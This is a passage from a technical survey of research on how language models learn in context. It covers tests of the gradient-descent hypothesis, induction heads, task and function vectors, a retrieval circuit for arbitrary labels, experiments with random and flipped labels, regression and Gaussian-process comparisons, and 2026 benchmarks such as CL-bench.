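If GPT acquired implicit gradient descent in training, the resemblance to fine-tuning should disappear in a network with random weights. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the smaller model's architecture on five of the datasets. On four of them, the similarity of attention outputs was at least as high in the untrained network as in the trained one, even though an untrained network can't learn from examples. On SST-2, the untrained network scored 0.09 and the trained one 0.05. The trained model did better on a corrected measure of attention patterns, but only on three of the five datasets.

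Part of the original similarity also came from Dai and colleagues scaling every attention output to the same length before measuring how it had changed. Suppose the original output is a vector $z$ of length 1, the prompt adds a random vector $r$, and fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector $r'$, where $r$ and $r'$ each have a squared length of 3. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so both new outputs have a length of about 2. After scaling, the two changes are $(r-z)/2$ and $(r'-z)/2$. Both contain $-z$, which gives them a cosine similarity of about 1/4 even though $r$ and $r'$ are unrelated. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average score fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

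Deutch and colleagues point out that in-context learning and fine-tuning also differ in how information travels through the network. In a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, a restriction they call layer causality. Fine-tuning measures the error at the end of the network and sends it backward, so the change to layer 5 depends on layer 20. They therefore designed a version of gradient descent in which each layer predicts the next token and is updated using only the error of its own prediction. The similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, and that of changes in attention patterns from 0.27 to 0.34, but both are still low.

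### Differences in behavior

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the outputs of in-context learning and gradient descent in LLaMA-7B. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues prompted the model with the same eight news articles in ten different orders and found that its output probabilities changed with the order. They changed more than those of models fine-tuned with SGD or Adam, two variants of gradient descent whose results can depend on order.

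Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens. The prompted model shared fewer of these with any fine-tuned version than with itself when the examples were reordered. Fine-tuning also needed far more data than prompting. On the news articles, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues describe fine-tuning's results with 512 examples as comparable to those of prompting with a few.

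These results rule out an exact match with fine-tuning but are weaker evidence against an approximate one. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes over a handful of examples, which risks overfitting. Models fine-tuned with different settings also tended to share few top tokens with each other. Some of the order effects may come from positional encoding, as Chlon and colleagues found in Qwen models, rather than from the learning procedure.

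They also object that the query and key matrices von Oswald and colleagues built by hand are much sparser than LLaMA's. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the hand-built matrices would be zero. But rotating the coordinates in which a network stores its vectors would fill in those zeros without changing the computation, so a model with dense matrices could still be running the algorithm.

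Both groups make a good case against the idea that prompting imitates fine-tuning of GPT's own weights. Von Oswald and colleagues instead claimed that attention layers improve a small temporary model held in the activations. This process respects layer causality, and comparing GPT with a fine-tuned copy of itself wouldn't necessarily detect it. Researchers therefore have to identify the parts of the model that process the examples and work out what they compute.

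### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that one such part, the induction head, might account for most in-context learning. This is the circuit that Gibson and colleagues later found counting pairs in their Markov-chain networks. In the text "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", with one token per word, an earlier head copies each preceding token forward and the induction head looks for a copy that matches the current token:

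| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mrs | Dursley | met | Mrs |
| Preceding token, copied in | none | Mrs | Dursley | met |
| Copied token matches "Mrs"? | no | yes | no | no |

Only position 2 matches, so the induction head attends to it and raises the probability of "Dursley". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training. But in the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" once they had induction heads, because every earlier "Mrs" in the passage had been followed by "Dursley".

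Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and an advantage of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period.

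One-layer models, which can't chain two heads, showed no such jump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include the preceding token's key, one-layer models improved too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The researchers had no removal experiments for the largest models and relied mainly on correlations.

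Some induction heads match more than exact tokens. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues tested one on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a color and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. When the model had to predict a number, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. Olsson and colleagues compare this to a nearest-neighbor algorithm, which predicts a label from the most similar stored examples.

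### Task vectors and function vectors

Copying works less well for a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer, "Yellow", isn't in the examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model condenses the examples into a single vector, which then determines how it treats the new input. They tested this by separating the two stages:

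1. They ran the model on the examples followed by an irrelevant input, such as "Plum →".
2. They saved the activation vector at the last arrow, partway through the layers. This is the task vector.
3. They ran the model on "Corn →" alone, with no examples, and patched the saved vector in at the same layer.

In the last step, the vector was the model's only source of information about the task. Across 18 simple tasks and several open models, including LLaMA and GPT-J, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with ordinary prompting. With neither the vector nor the examples, accuracy was 10–20%.

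Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector conflicts with the prompt. They gave LLaMA examples of moving to the next letter of the alphabet but patched in the vector for capitalizing letters. LLaMA capitalized the new letter 77% of the time, even though it could still use the examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced similar vectors to particular attention heads. For each of the 448 heads in GPT-J, they averaged the head's output over prompts that demonstrated a task, such as giving antonyms. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, replaced that head's output with the average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The sum of the average outputs of the ten most effective heads is the function vector. Adding it to the model's activations restored much of the accuracy that good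 examples provide:

| Model | Shuffled labels | Same, with vector | No examples | Same, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These are averages over six tasks, counting only items the model gets right with ten proper examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word X, it usually means", GPT-J almost never produced the antonym of X on its own, but did so 68% of the time with the antonym vector.

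Later work suggests that this information is compact. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) corrupted the examples in prompts about factual relations so that the examples no longer showed a consistent relation, then patched in activations from a clean prompt. In Llama-3-8B, which uses 4,096 numbers per token, patching a subspace of about 70 dimensions restored 79% of the lost accuracy, while patching everything outside that subspace restored none. Tang and colleagues don't claim to have found the full circuit.

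How models form these vectors is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds function vectors with less compute by replacing the search over patches with a measurement that takes one forward pass per prompt.

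GPT-J could already give antonyms and name capitals, so a vector that makes it do so is most naturally interpreted as a pointer to a stored skill. Todd and colleagues describe the function vector as triggering a procedure rather than performing one. This supports task recognition. Task vectors might also carry something new, as they did in Gibson and colleagues' simplified network, but tasks GPT-J could already do can't test that.

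### Which heads matter for few-shot prompts

Induction heads and the heads that carry function vectors could both be responsible for in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They scored every head on both abilities, using repeated sequences of random tokens for induction and the method of Todd and colleagues for function vectors. The top 2% of heads on each score had no overlap in seven models and 5–15% overlap in the other five. But the scores were correlated, so a head that scored high on one usually scored above most heads on the other.

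That correlation had confounded earlier experiments. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the best induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell, which seemed to confirm that induction mattered. But in models with more than a billion weights, removing only induction heads that didn't also rank high for function vectors lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the best induction heads still caused a large drop, and the difference grew with model size.

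The two groups also measured in-context learning differently. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of ordinary text than the 50th. In all but the smallest models, removing induction heads did more harm to this measure, while removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot accuracy, measured after ten worked examples. The two forms of in-context learning therefore depend on different heads. The few-shot comparison slightly favors function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt chose those heads for their effect on few-shot answers, although they used separate tasks for choosing and testing.

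Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism.

### A circuit for arbitrary labels

Labels such as Foo and Bar test task learning more directly, because the model can't have stored their meaning in pretraining. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) handle them. None of the models had further training to follow instructions. A prompt of the kind they used looks like this:

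```
The room was dirty and far too noisy     → bar
We loved every minute of the concert     → foo
My parcel arrived late and broken        →
```

As the model reads the prompt, each label token becomes a slot in a memory. Besides the label itself, it comes to hold the class of the sentence before it, such as "complaint" or "praise". At the final arrow, later heads look for slots whose class matches that of the new sentence and copy the labels stored there. In Qwen3-4B, the main parts are:

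| Part | Location | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate detectors | 16 heads, layers 1–9 | Mark labels that have appeared before |
| Writers | About 20 heads, layers 10–23 | Add each sentence's class to its label token |
| Query heads | 2 heads, layers 22–23 | Supply the class of the new sentence |
| Readers | About 90 heads, upper layers | Find slots of the same class and copy their labels |
| Brakes | 24 heads, layers 22–34 | Lower the probability of the most recent label |
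| Copiers | Heads in layers 30–35 | Turn the copied labels into output probabilities |

In the attention formula, the class is the slot's key and the label is its value. Gao and Gao separated the two by patching between prompts that differed by a single change. When they exchanged foo and bar throughout, the answer flipped, and patching only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the effect in the sharpest readers came through the keys, not the values. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class barely changed the answer, so the slot affects the answer through the sentence's class, not its wording.

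Gao and Gao measured each effect on the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Removing 20 reader heads lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. They also patched in the outputs of 20 reader heads from a prompt with the opposite answer. This produced about 60% of the total change in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama.

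No single reader is necessary, since no head in Qwen directly adds more than about 0.2 nats to the answer. The readers are biased toward recent slots, and the brakes correct this bias. Removing the brakes nearly tripled the average margin but left the model biased toward whichever label came last.

### When the model ignores the examples

The circuit depends on labels repeating in the prompt. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. If no label repeats, most of the readers' attention goes to the first token of the prompt, and they copy nothing useful. A repeated label produces a signal at the final arrow that shifts their attention to the slots. When Gao and Gao artificially added this signal to prompts without repeats, the readers became more likely to use the slots.

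They then trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task. The switch developed only when training included prompts whose unrepeated labels didn't help predict the answer. This suggests that pretrained models have the switch because, in ordinary text, unrepeated labels are a poor sign of a consistent rule.

More examples don't strengthen the answer indefinitely. If $n$ of the $N$ slots match the new sentence, a simple softmax model predicts that a reader's share of attention on them will be

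$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + c}$$

where $L$ is the advantage of a matching slot over a non-matching one and $c$ covers the rest of the prompt, including the first token. With $L = 2$ and $c = 30$, for example, six matches out of 12 would get 55% of the attention and nine out of 18 would get 63%. Fitted to prompts with 12 examples, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen. But it predicted too much attention for over 90% of heads when there were 18 examples. One reader gave its matching slots 18% of its attention when there were six and 19% when there were nine. Extra examples divide a nearly fixed amount of attention between them, so they can average out mistakes in the labels but add little to the strength of the answer.

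### How complete the circuit is

To test whether they had found all the important parts, Gao and Gao kept the heads they had identified and replaced the output of every other head at the final arrow. An early version with 79 heads preserved about 60% of Qwen's margin. Further searches expanded the set to 189 of the model's 1,152 heads. With these alone, the model did better on invented labels than it did intact, partly because many of the omitted heads had been reducing the margin. Random sets of the same size preserved almost none of the margin. This test covers only how the model reads the slots, because the rest of the network still ran normally while the model stored the examples.

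Removing the duplicate-detector heads in Qwen moved the repetition signal only about halfway to its level in prompts without repeats, and Gao and Gao don't know what accounts for the other half of the difference. In SmolLM3 and Llama, removing these heads weakened the signal but did not change the answers in the way Gao and Gao had predicted.

They limit their claims to choosing between two labels for short sentences, with up to 12 examples. They found the same parts in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and the attention heads they identified in Qwen3-4B still accounted for most of the effect after instruction training. They didn't study larger models, long answers, or tasks with many classes.

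The readers also help explain an apparent conflict with Yin and Steinhardt. Gao and Gao describe the readers as induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. A test with random tokens could miss such heads, since random tokens have no class to match. Finding that ordinary induction heads are unimportant therefore doesn't rule out an important role for retrieval.

### Whether a lookup counts as learning

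Gao and Gao's circuit works much like a nearest-neighbor method. Nearest-neighbor methods are among the oldest learning algorithms, and they satisfy Kirsch and colleagues' definition because their predictions improve as the set of examples grows. The circuit also depends on which label follows which sentence, so it does more than task recognition as Pan and colleagues define it.

The circuit's measure of similarity, which pretraining fixed in the weights, limits what it can learn. Gao and Gao tested rules based on word parity, the third letter of a word or the digits in a number. The models never learned these rules, however many examples they were given, and the researchers found no sign that the activations represented the relevant classes in a form the circuit could use. When they wrote a class signal into the activations by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%, so the rest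 of the circuit could use a new class if something supplied it. Gao and Gao caution that the link between what a model represents and what it can learn is only a correlation. It does fit the way the circuit works, since the model learns from the prompt that "bar" goes with complaints by using a concept of complaints it learned in pretraining.

Gradient descent in the activations would have a similar limit, because it can only fit features that the network already computes. On this task it is also hard to distinguish from a lookup, because the prediction after a single gradient step from zero is a sum of labels weighted by similarity. For example, complaints and "bar" can be coded as −1, and praise and "foo" as +1. With two complaints labeled "bar" and one compliment labeled "foo", a new complaint then gets $-1-1-1 = -3$, which means "bar". A lookup that adds up the labels in the matching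 slots also gives "bar".

Only further steps, in which later layers correct the remaining errors, would distinguish gradient descent from retrieval. Gao and Gao found no such step and concluded that in-context learning is retrieval in their setting. But their task had two classes and one relevant feature, which leaves little error to correct after a single pass. A better test of whether language models ever do more than retrieve would use prompts whose answers depend on several features at once, with weights the model must infer from the examples.

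## Whether language models learn new mappings from examples

Researchers can also separate task recognition from task learning without looking inside a model, by altering the examples in a prompt and checking whether the answers change. Early experiments altered the labels and produced results that seemed to contradict each other. Later experiments used numerical problems in which the model has to infer several quantities at once.

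### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt held 16 examples. In one condition, they replaced every label with one picked at random from the possible labels. A model that learned the task only from how inputs were paired with labels would then do no better than guessing. But average scores fell by only 2.6 percentage points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

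When every label in the prompt was wrong, GPT-J still got 97% of the benefit of correct examples on multiple-choice questions, but its classification score fell by nearly 10 points.

Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered most models' scores by 3–16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5–16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The examples seem to have helped mainly through task recognition, by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

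### Flipped and arbitrary labels

A year later, Wei and colleagues found that some larger models do follow the labels in their examples. They tested five model families on seven tasks, with 16 examples per class. In the flipped condition, every positive example had the label "negative" and vice versa. They graded answers by the true labels, so a model that follows the examples scores below 50%.

The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the flipped labels. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. No GPT-3 model, not even the largest, fell clearly below 50%.

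Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when given arbitrary labels such as Foo and Bar. In one task, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion weights did no better than guessing, while the 540-billion-weight model did well.

Training PaLM to follow instructions made it better at learning arbitrary labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest version, but worse at learning flipped ones. No instruction-trained PaLM model fell below 50% accuracy on the original labels, as it would have if it had followed the flipped ones. Instruction training doesn't always prevent a model from following flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 had also had some and still followed them.

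### How the results fit together

Pan and colleagues measured recognition and learning separately on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. They measured recognition by giving the examples random labels. To measure learning, they removed all instructions from the prompt and used numbers, letters or symbols as labels. They reassigned these labels for each prompt because even "0" was slightly associated with "negative".

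With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With arbitrary labels, small models gained little from extra examples, but large ones gained a lot. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to do as well as they did with the real labels.

Model size explains most of the disagreement. Min and colleagues mainly used models with up to 13 billion weights, which recognized tasks but learned few new mappings. Pan and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between correct and random labels widened in larger models.

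Larger models may have become better at recognition even though their results with random labels stayed flat. A model that learns mappings will also learn wrong ones from random labels, and these could have cancelled out the improvement.

Random labels also change how often each label appears. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) describes a control that avoids this by shuffling the outputs among the same inputs. It can be used with models of language, genomes, proteins, images and other data. If accuracy drops, the model was using the pairing between inputs and outputs. The control is weaker when outputs repeat, because some pairs stay the same. With four positive and four negative examples, for instance, a random shuffle leaves about half the pairs unchanged.

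The Bayesian account offers a simple explanation of why the largest GPT-3 model could learn arbitrary labels but not follow flipped ones. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that "negative" goes with complaints, and each flipped example favors the opposite pairing by two to one. Ten examples bring the odds only to about even, so the model is still guessing. With arbitrary labels such as Foo and Bar, the odds start even, so one example is enough to favor the correct pairing.

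### Preferences that examples don't erase

That explanation is incomplete. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2024) found that models could learn truly novel tasks from a prompt, but that adding more examples with flipped labels did not overcome the lasting effect of associations from pretraining. Labels near the end of the prompt also had more influence than earlier ones.

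Small models still have trouble with flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their predictions on two sets of film reviews matched the flipped labels about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The flipped examples disrupted the usual association between sentiment and label but didn't teach the models the opposite one, much as happened with GPT-3.

How strongly a model relies on such associations depends on its training. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes giving instruction-trained PaLM models further training on tasks whose labels were arbitrary symbols. The models then became much better at following flipped labels, by an average of 26.5% for the smallest and 34.0% for the largest, although this training included no flipped labels. Similarly, Chan and colleagues found that small transformers learned more from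 context when an item's meaning changed between training sequences.

Developers have since replaced the large models tested in these experiments, including GPT-3 and PaLM. The results show that pretraining on text can produce task learning, but the model sizes at which it appeared are specific to the models of 2020–2023.

### Language models as regressors

Regression is a harder test of learning than choosing between two labels, a simple task that the circuit Gao and Gao found could do by retrieval.

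Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave 12 language models regression problems written out as text. Each prompt listed 50 examples and asked for the output of a new input, with an instruction to reply with the number alone. One set of problems had three inputs, of which only one affected the output:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
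| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

The coefficient was a random number between 0 and 100, so always answering zero would give an average error of about 40. The researchers rounded the inputs to two decimals, which by itself causes an average error of roughly 0.1. Claude 3's result was therefore close to the best possible.

Vacareanu and colleagues emphasize that language models beat random forests and gradient boosting, but those methods fit straight lines poorly because they divide the inputs into regions and predict a constant in each. It is more impressive that Claude 3 matched linear regression, because it had to work out from the examples that the function was linear and which input mattered.

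The models also did well on curved functions. To reduce the chance that they had seen a function before, the researchers invented new ones, including a sloping line with waves on it:

$$y = x + 10\sin\left(\frac{5\pi x}{100}\right) + 10\cos\left(\frac{6\pi x}{100}\right)$$

Eight of the ten best methods on this function were language models. The small transformers that Yadlowsky and colleagues trained on lines and waves separately failed on sums like this one. But the language models may not have identified the formula. With 50 examples between 0 and 100, neighboring inputs are about 2 apart, and the shorter wave repeats only every 33, so drawing a smooth curve through nearby points would also work.

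The models did much worse on functions generated by neural networks with random weights, although they still generally beat simple guesses such as the average output. Garg and colleagues' transformer did well on such functions after being trained on them. Language models may be best at the kinds of function that people write down, as one would expect if pretraining sets their prior.

The models' explanations don't reveal the method either. Vacareanu and colleagues found that the reasoning a model gave sometimes didn't match the number it predicted.

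### Comparison with Gaussian processes

To judge how efficiently a model learns, researchers need to know how well an ideal learner would do with the same examples. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, arranged this by drawing their functions from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs tend to agree, depending on the distance between them. For a known kernel, Bayes' rule gives the best prediction for a new input:

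$$\hat{y} = k_*^\top\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,y$$

Here $y$ lists the example outputs, $K$ holds the kernel values between pairs of examples, $k_*$ holds those between the new input and each example, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance.

Akata and colleagues used one kernel that produces functions as jagged as a stock chart and another that produces smooth ones. They gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights up to 49 examples of each function. The models' errors fell as examples accumulated and generally approached those of Gaussian process regression. The two larger models did better than the smallest and did not differ significantly from each other.

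When given few examples of the most rapidly varying functions, the models beat the Gaussian process. No method can beat an ideal predictor on average, so the Gaussian process was evidently only an approximation of one.

The models' errors were also well below those of a forecaster that copies the output of the nearest example. Akata and colleagues take this as evidence that the models don't simply recall earlier examples, but the baseline is very weak because the noise in the settings they report has the same variance as the functions. Even when a new input is identical to one in the prompt, copying the old output adds the old noise to the new, which makes the error as large as that of always answering zero. The Gaussian process allows for the noise by halving the old output. The decline in the models' errors towards those of the Gaussian process is therefore better evidence of learning,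 though the noise limits how far the errors can fall. Even perfect knowledge of the function would reduce the average error by only 29% compared with always answering zero.

To find out which functions the models are biased toward, Akata and colleagues calculated how probable the models' predictions would be under different kernels. The predictions were most probable under the roughest kernel for functions of one input, and under the smoothest for functions of three or four. Human learners seem to favor smooth functions regardless of the number of inputs.

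Akata and colleagues warn that part of this apparent bias toward rough functions comes from the measure. A rough kernel spreads its forecasts widely, so it gives some probability to almost any prediction. When they applied the same test to a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel, it also appeared biased toward rough functions. After a correction, smoother kernels scored higher in some cases, though the models still seemed biased toward functions that change over short distances.

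Further training could shift these expectations. When Akata and colleagues trained small add-on matrices for the 8-billion-weight model on smooth functions, the model's errors on new smooth functions moved closer to those of the Gaussian process baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers tended to make its predictions on rough functions less plausible, but reinforcement learning, which rewarded predictions for being close to the truth, did not.

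### De Wynter's formal argument

The regression results show learning on problems with numerical structure. In "Is In-Context Learning Learning?", de Wynter asks whether it also holds up on symbolic tasks, starting from a formal definition. PAC learning (short for "probably approximately correct") is a standard framework in which a learner succeeds if its error is probably small. In de Wynter's version, the learner $f$ first sees examples from a distribution $P$. It has learned the task if, for a dataset $E$ from any other distribution over the same inputs,

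$$\Pr[\text{error}(f, E) \le \epsilon] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers. The definition doesn't specify how the learner stores what it has learned. A frozen model together with its prompt can therefore count as $f$, and in-context learning qualifies as a learning process. Whether it actually meets the bound on a given task is a matter for experiment.

A method can pass the textbook test for PAC learning and still fail de Wynter's stricter one, because the textbook version tests a learner only on the distribution that supplied its examples.

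In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) also used PAC learning but included pretraining in their framework. They concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. De Wynter's argument doesn't refute this, because a model that identifies the right task from its examples also has a low error.

De Wynter also argues that instructions should matter less as examples accumulate. As in the Bayesian account, each example multiplies the odds again, while the instruction multiplies them only once. Seven examples that each favor one answer by 2 to 1 therefore outweigh an instruction that favors a different answer by 100 to 1, because their combined odds are 128 to 1.

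### De Wynter's experiment

To test learning in practice, de Wynter ran GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 on nine tasks, with 1.89 million test predictions per model. One task was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros, and another whether a string contains "abcabb". Others involved mazes, reversed strings and the balance in a vending machine. The data used as little natural language as possible, so that models couldn't rely on the meanings of words. Prompts contained up to 100 examples, and 5% of all labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that has learned the task can reach only about 95% accuracy.

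The table compares the best average accuracy of the four models with the best of three conventional methods (decision trees, nearest neighbors and a small neural network). Guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "abcabb" | 94% | 87% |
| Even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Stack of symbols after a series of operations | 73% | 72% |
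| Second half reverses the first | 61% | 72% |

De Wynter puts much weight on how uneven these results are. Average accuracy was 94% on the "abcabb" task but 63% on solving a maze, although both need only a finite-state machine, a simple device that reads its input once and has no separate memory. But tasks that need the same kind of machine can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn, and the conventional methods' scores varied too. Those methods also trained on 2,000 examples, 20 times as many as the longest prompt contained.

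Accuracy improved with more examples under every style of prompt, and most steeply when the prompt contained examples but no instructions. Part of that gain came from learning the format, since De Wynter counted any answer in the wrong format as an error. With two examples and no instructions, average accuracy on several yes-or-no tasks was around 20%, far below what guessing would achieve. Models that learned only to answer "0" or "1" would have improved a great deal without learning the task.

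When de Wynter replaced the words in the instructions with random ones, accuracy was low at first but nearly matched that of the original instructions as more examples were added, as expected from the formal argument. In a separate test with GPT-4o, prompts with only negative examples did at least as well on average as balanced ones, though their results varied more. A learner that depended on comparing positive and negative examples would do badly on such prompts, so GPT-4o must have used other information, such as the instructions or regularities in the inputs.

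De Wynter then tested the models on inputs increasingly unlike the examples, such as mazes of a different size. Accuracy fell on average under every main prompt style. It fell most steeply with chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, although this style gave the best results on four of the tasks. Its fitted slope was −1.4, compared with −0.4 for examples alone, but it varied widely between cases. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real but fragile form of learning that picks up statistical regularities in the prompt rather than the rule behind them.

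The conventional methods also got worse on shifted inputs, except on the task of counting zeros, so this weakness is not unique to language models. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones have surpassed them. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. De Wynter expects them to do better but to remain uneven and sensitive to shifted inputs.

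### When more examples stop helping

How many examples help depends on what a model needs to get from them. With familiar labels, Min and colleagues found little improvement beyond eight examples. With arbitrary labels, the large models that Pan and colleagues tested were still improving at 32. In de Wynter's tests, where the models had to get the rule itself from the prompt, average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 examples. De Wynter reports that *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also found that more examples helped on both language and other problems, although its main results came from one model.

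This pattern fits the difference between recognition and learning. But more examples don't help if the model can't represent the rule. In one of de Wynter's tasks, the models had to compute a vending machine's final balance instead of checking a given balance. The best average accuracy was 16%, and extra examples made almost no difference.

Extra examples can also make predictions worse if they come from a different task. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions, then gave them prompts that switched from one to the other. The more linear examples came first, the worse the networks predicted the quadratic function. Additional quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the last. The training prompts had never switched tasks, so training had not rewarded the networks for discarding old examples.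 Language models are trained on many texts that change subject, so they may handle such switches better.

### Demonstrations on video

Video models can be used to test whether learning from examples depends on language. As with text, researchers must first find out what a model can do without examples. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, found that the video generator Veo 3 could detect edges, edit images and solve simple mazes without examples or task-specific training. If such a model succeeds at one of these tasks after watching a demonstration, it may only have recognized what the user wants.

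*Video In-Context Learning* reports that transformers trained only to continue videos can take a demonstration video as input and imitate it in a new scene. As with GPT-3, this ability was not the stated training objective.

*V-ICAL Bench* (September 2026) compared demonstrations with written rules. It tested four multimodal models (models that process images as well as text) on tasks in interactive environments, with or without a demonstration video and with either basic or detailed rules. The videos helped when the rules were basic but made little difference when the rules were detailed. Without a video, detailed rules raised scores by 2.0–7.3 points. A fuller description can therefore supply much of the information the models got from the videos.

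Demonstrations could even make performance worse. In CartPole, where the player moves a cart to keep a pole upright, models could balance the pole using prior knowledge of physics. When given a video demonstration, some misidentified which way the pole was leaning and lost control of it.

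## Frontier models learning unfamiliar material during use

The experiments described so far mostly gave models short lists of examples. At work, people more often want a model to follow a manual it has never seen, or to get better at a job while doing it. Several benchmarks from 2026 test these abilities in frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time. They give only indirect evidence about what happens in a forward pass, because the models can reason in writing and keep notes.

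### New knowledge in a document

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test whether models can learn new information from a long text and apply it. Experts prepared 500 texts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. They invented some of the material, altered facts in some of it, and chose the rest because it was too specialized or recent for models to know well.

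| Type of context | Example | Average input, in tokens | GPT-5.1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Laws and precedents of a fictional country | 8,300 | 25.3% |
| Rule systems | A new programming language | 12,200 | 23.7% |
| Procedures | A product manual | 8,500 | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Measurements of electrons in a magnetic field | 16,700 | 18.1% |

GPT-5.1 had the best overall score, 23.7%, and the ten models averaged 17.2%. Dou and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on 1,000 of the tasks without their contexts, and it solved 0.9%. Nearly all of its successes therefore depended on material in the prompt.

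The scores probably understate how much the models learned, because the grading is all or nothing. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer counts only if it meets every one. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it would solve only about $0.92^{16.6} \approx 25\%$ of the tasks. In one task about software for delivery drones, Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to call a function that didn't exist, but the alternative it wrote left out a mandatory airspace request and didn't specify which drone to send. The answer met two of the four requirements and scored zero. Some requirements concern format instead of knowledge, and about 35% of GPT-5.1's failures involved formatting errors.

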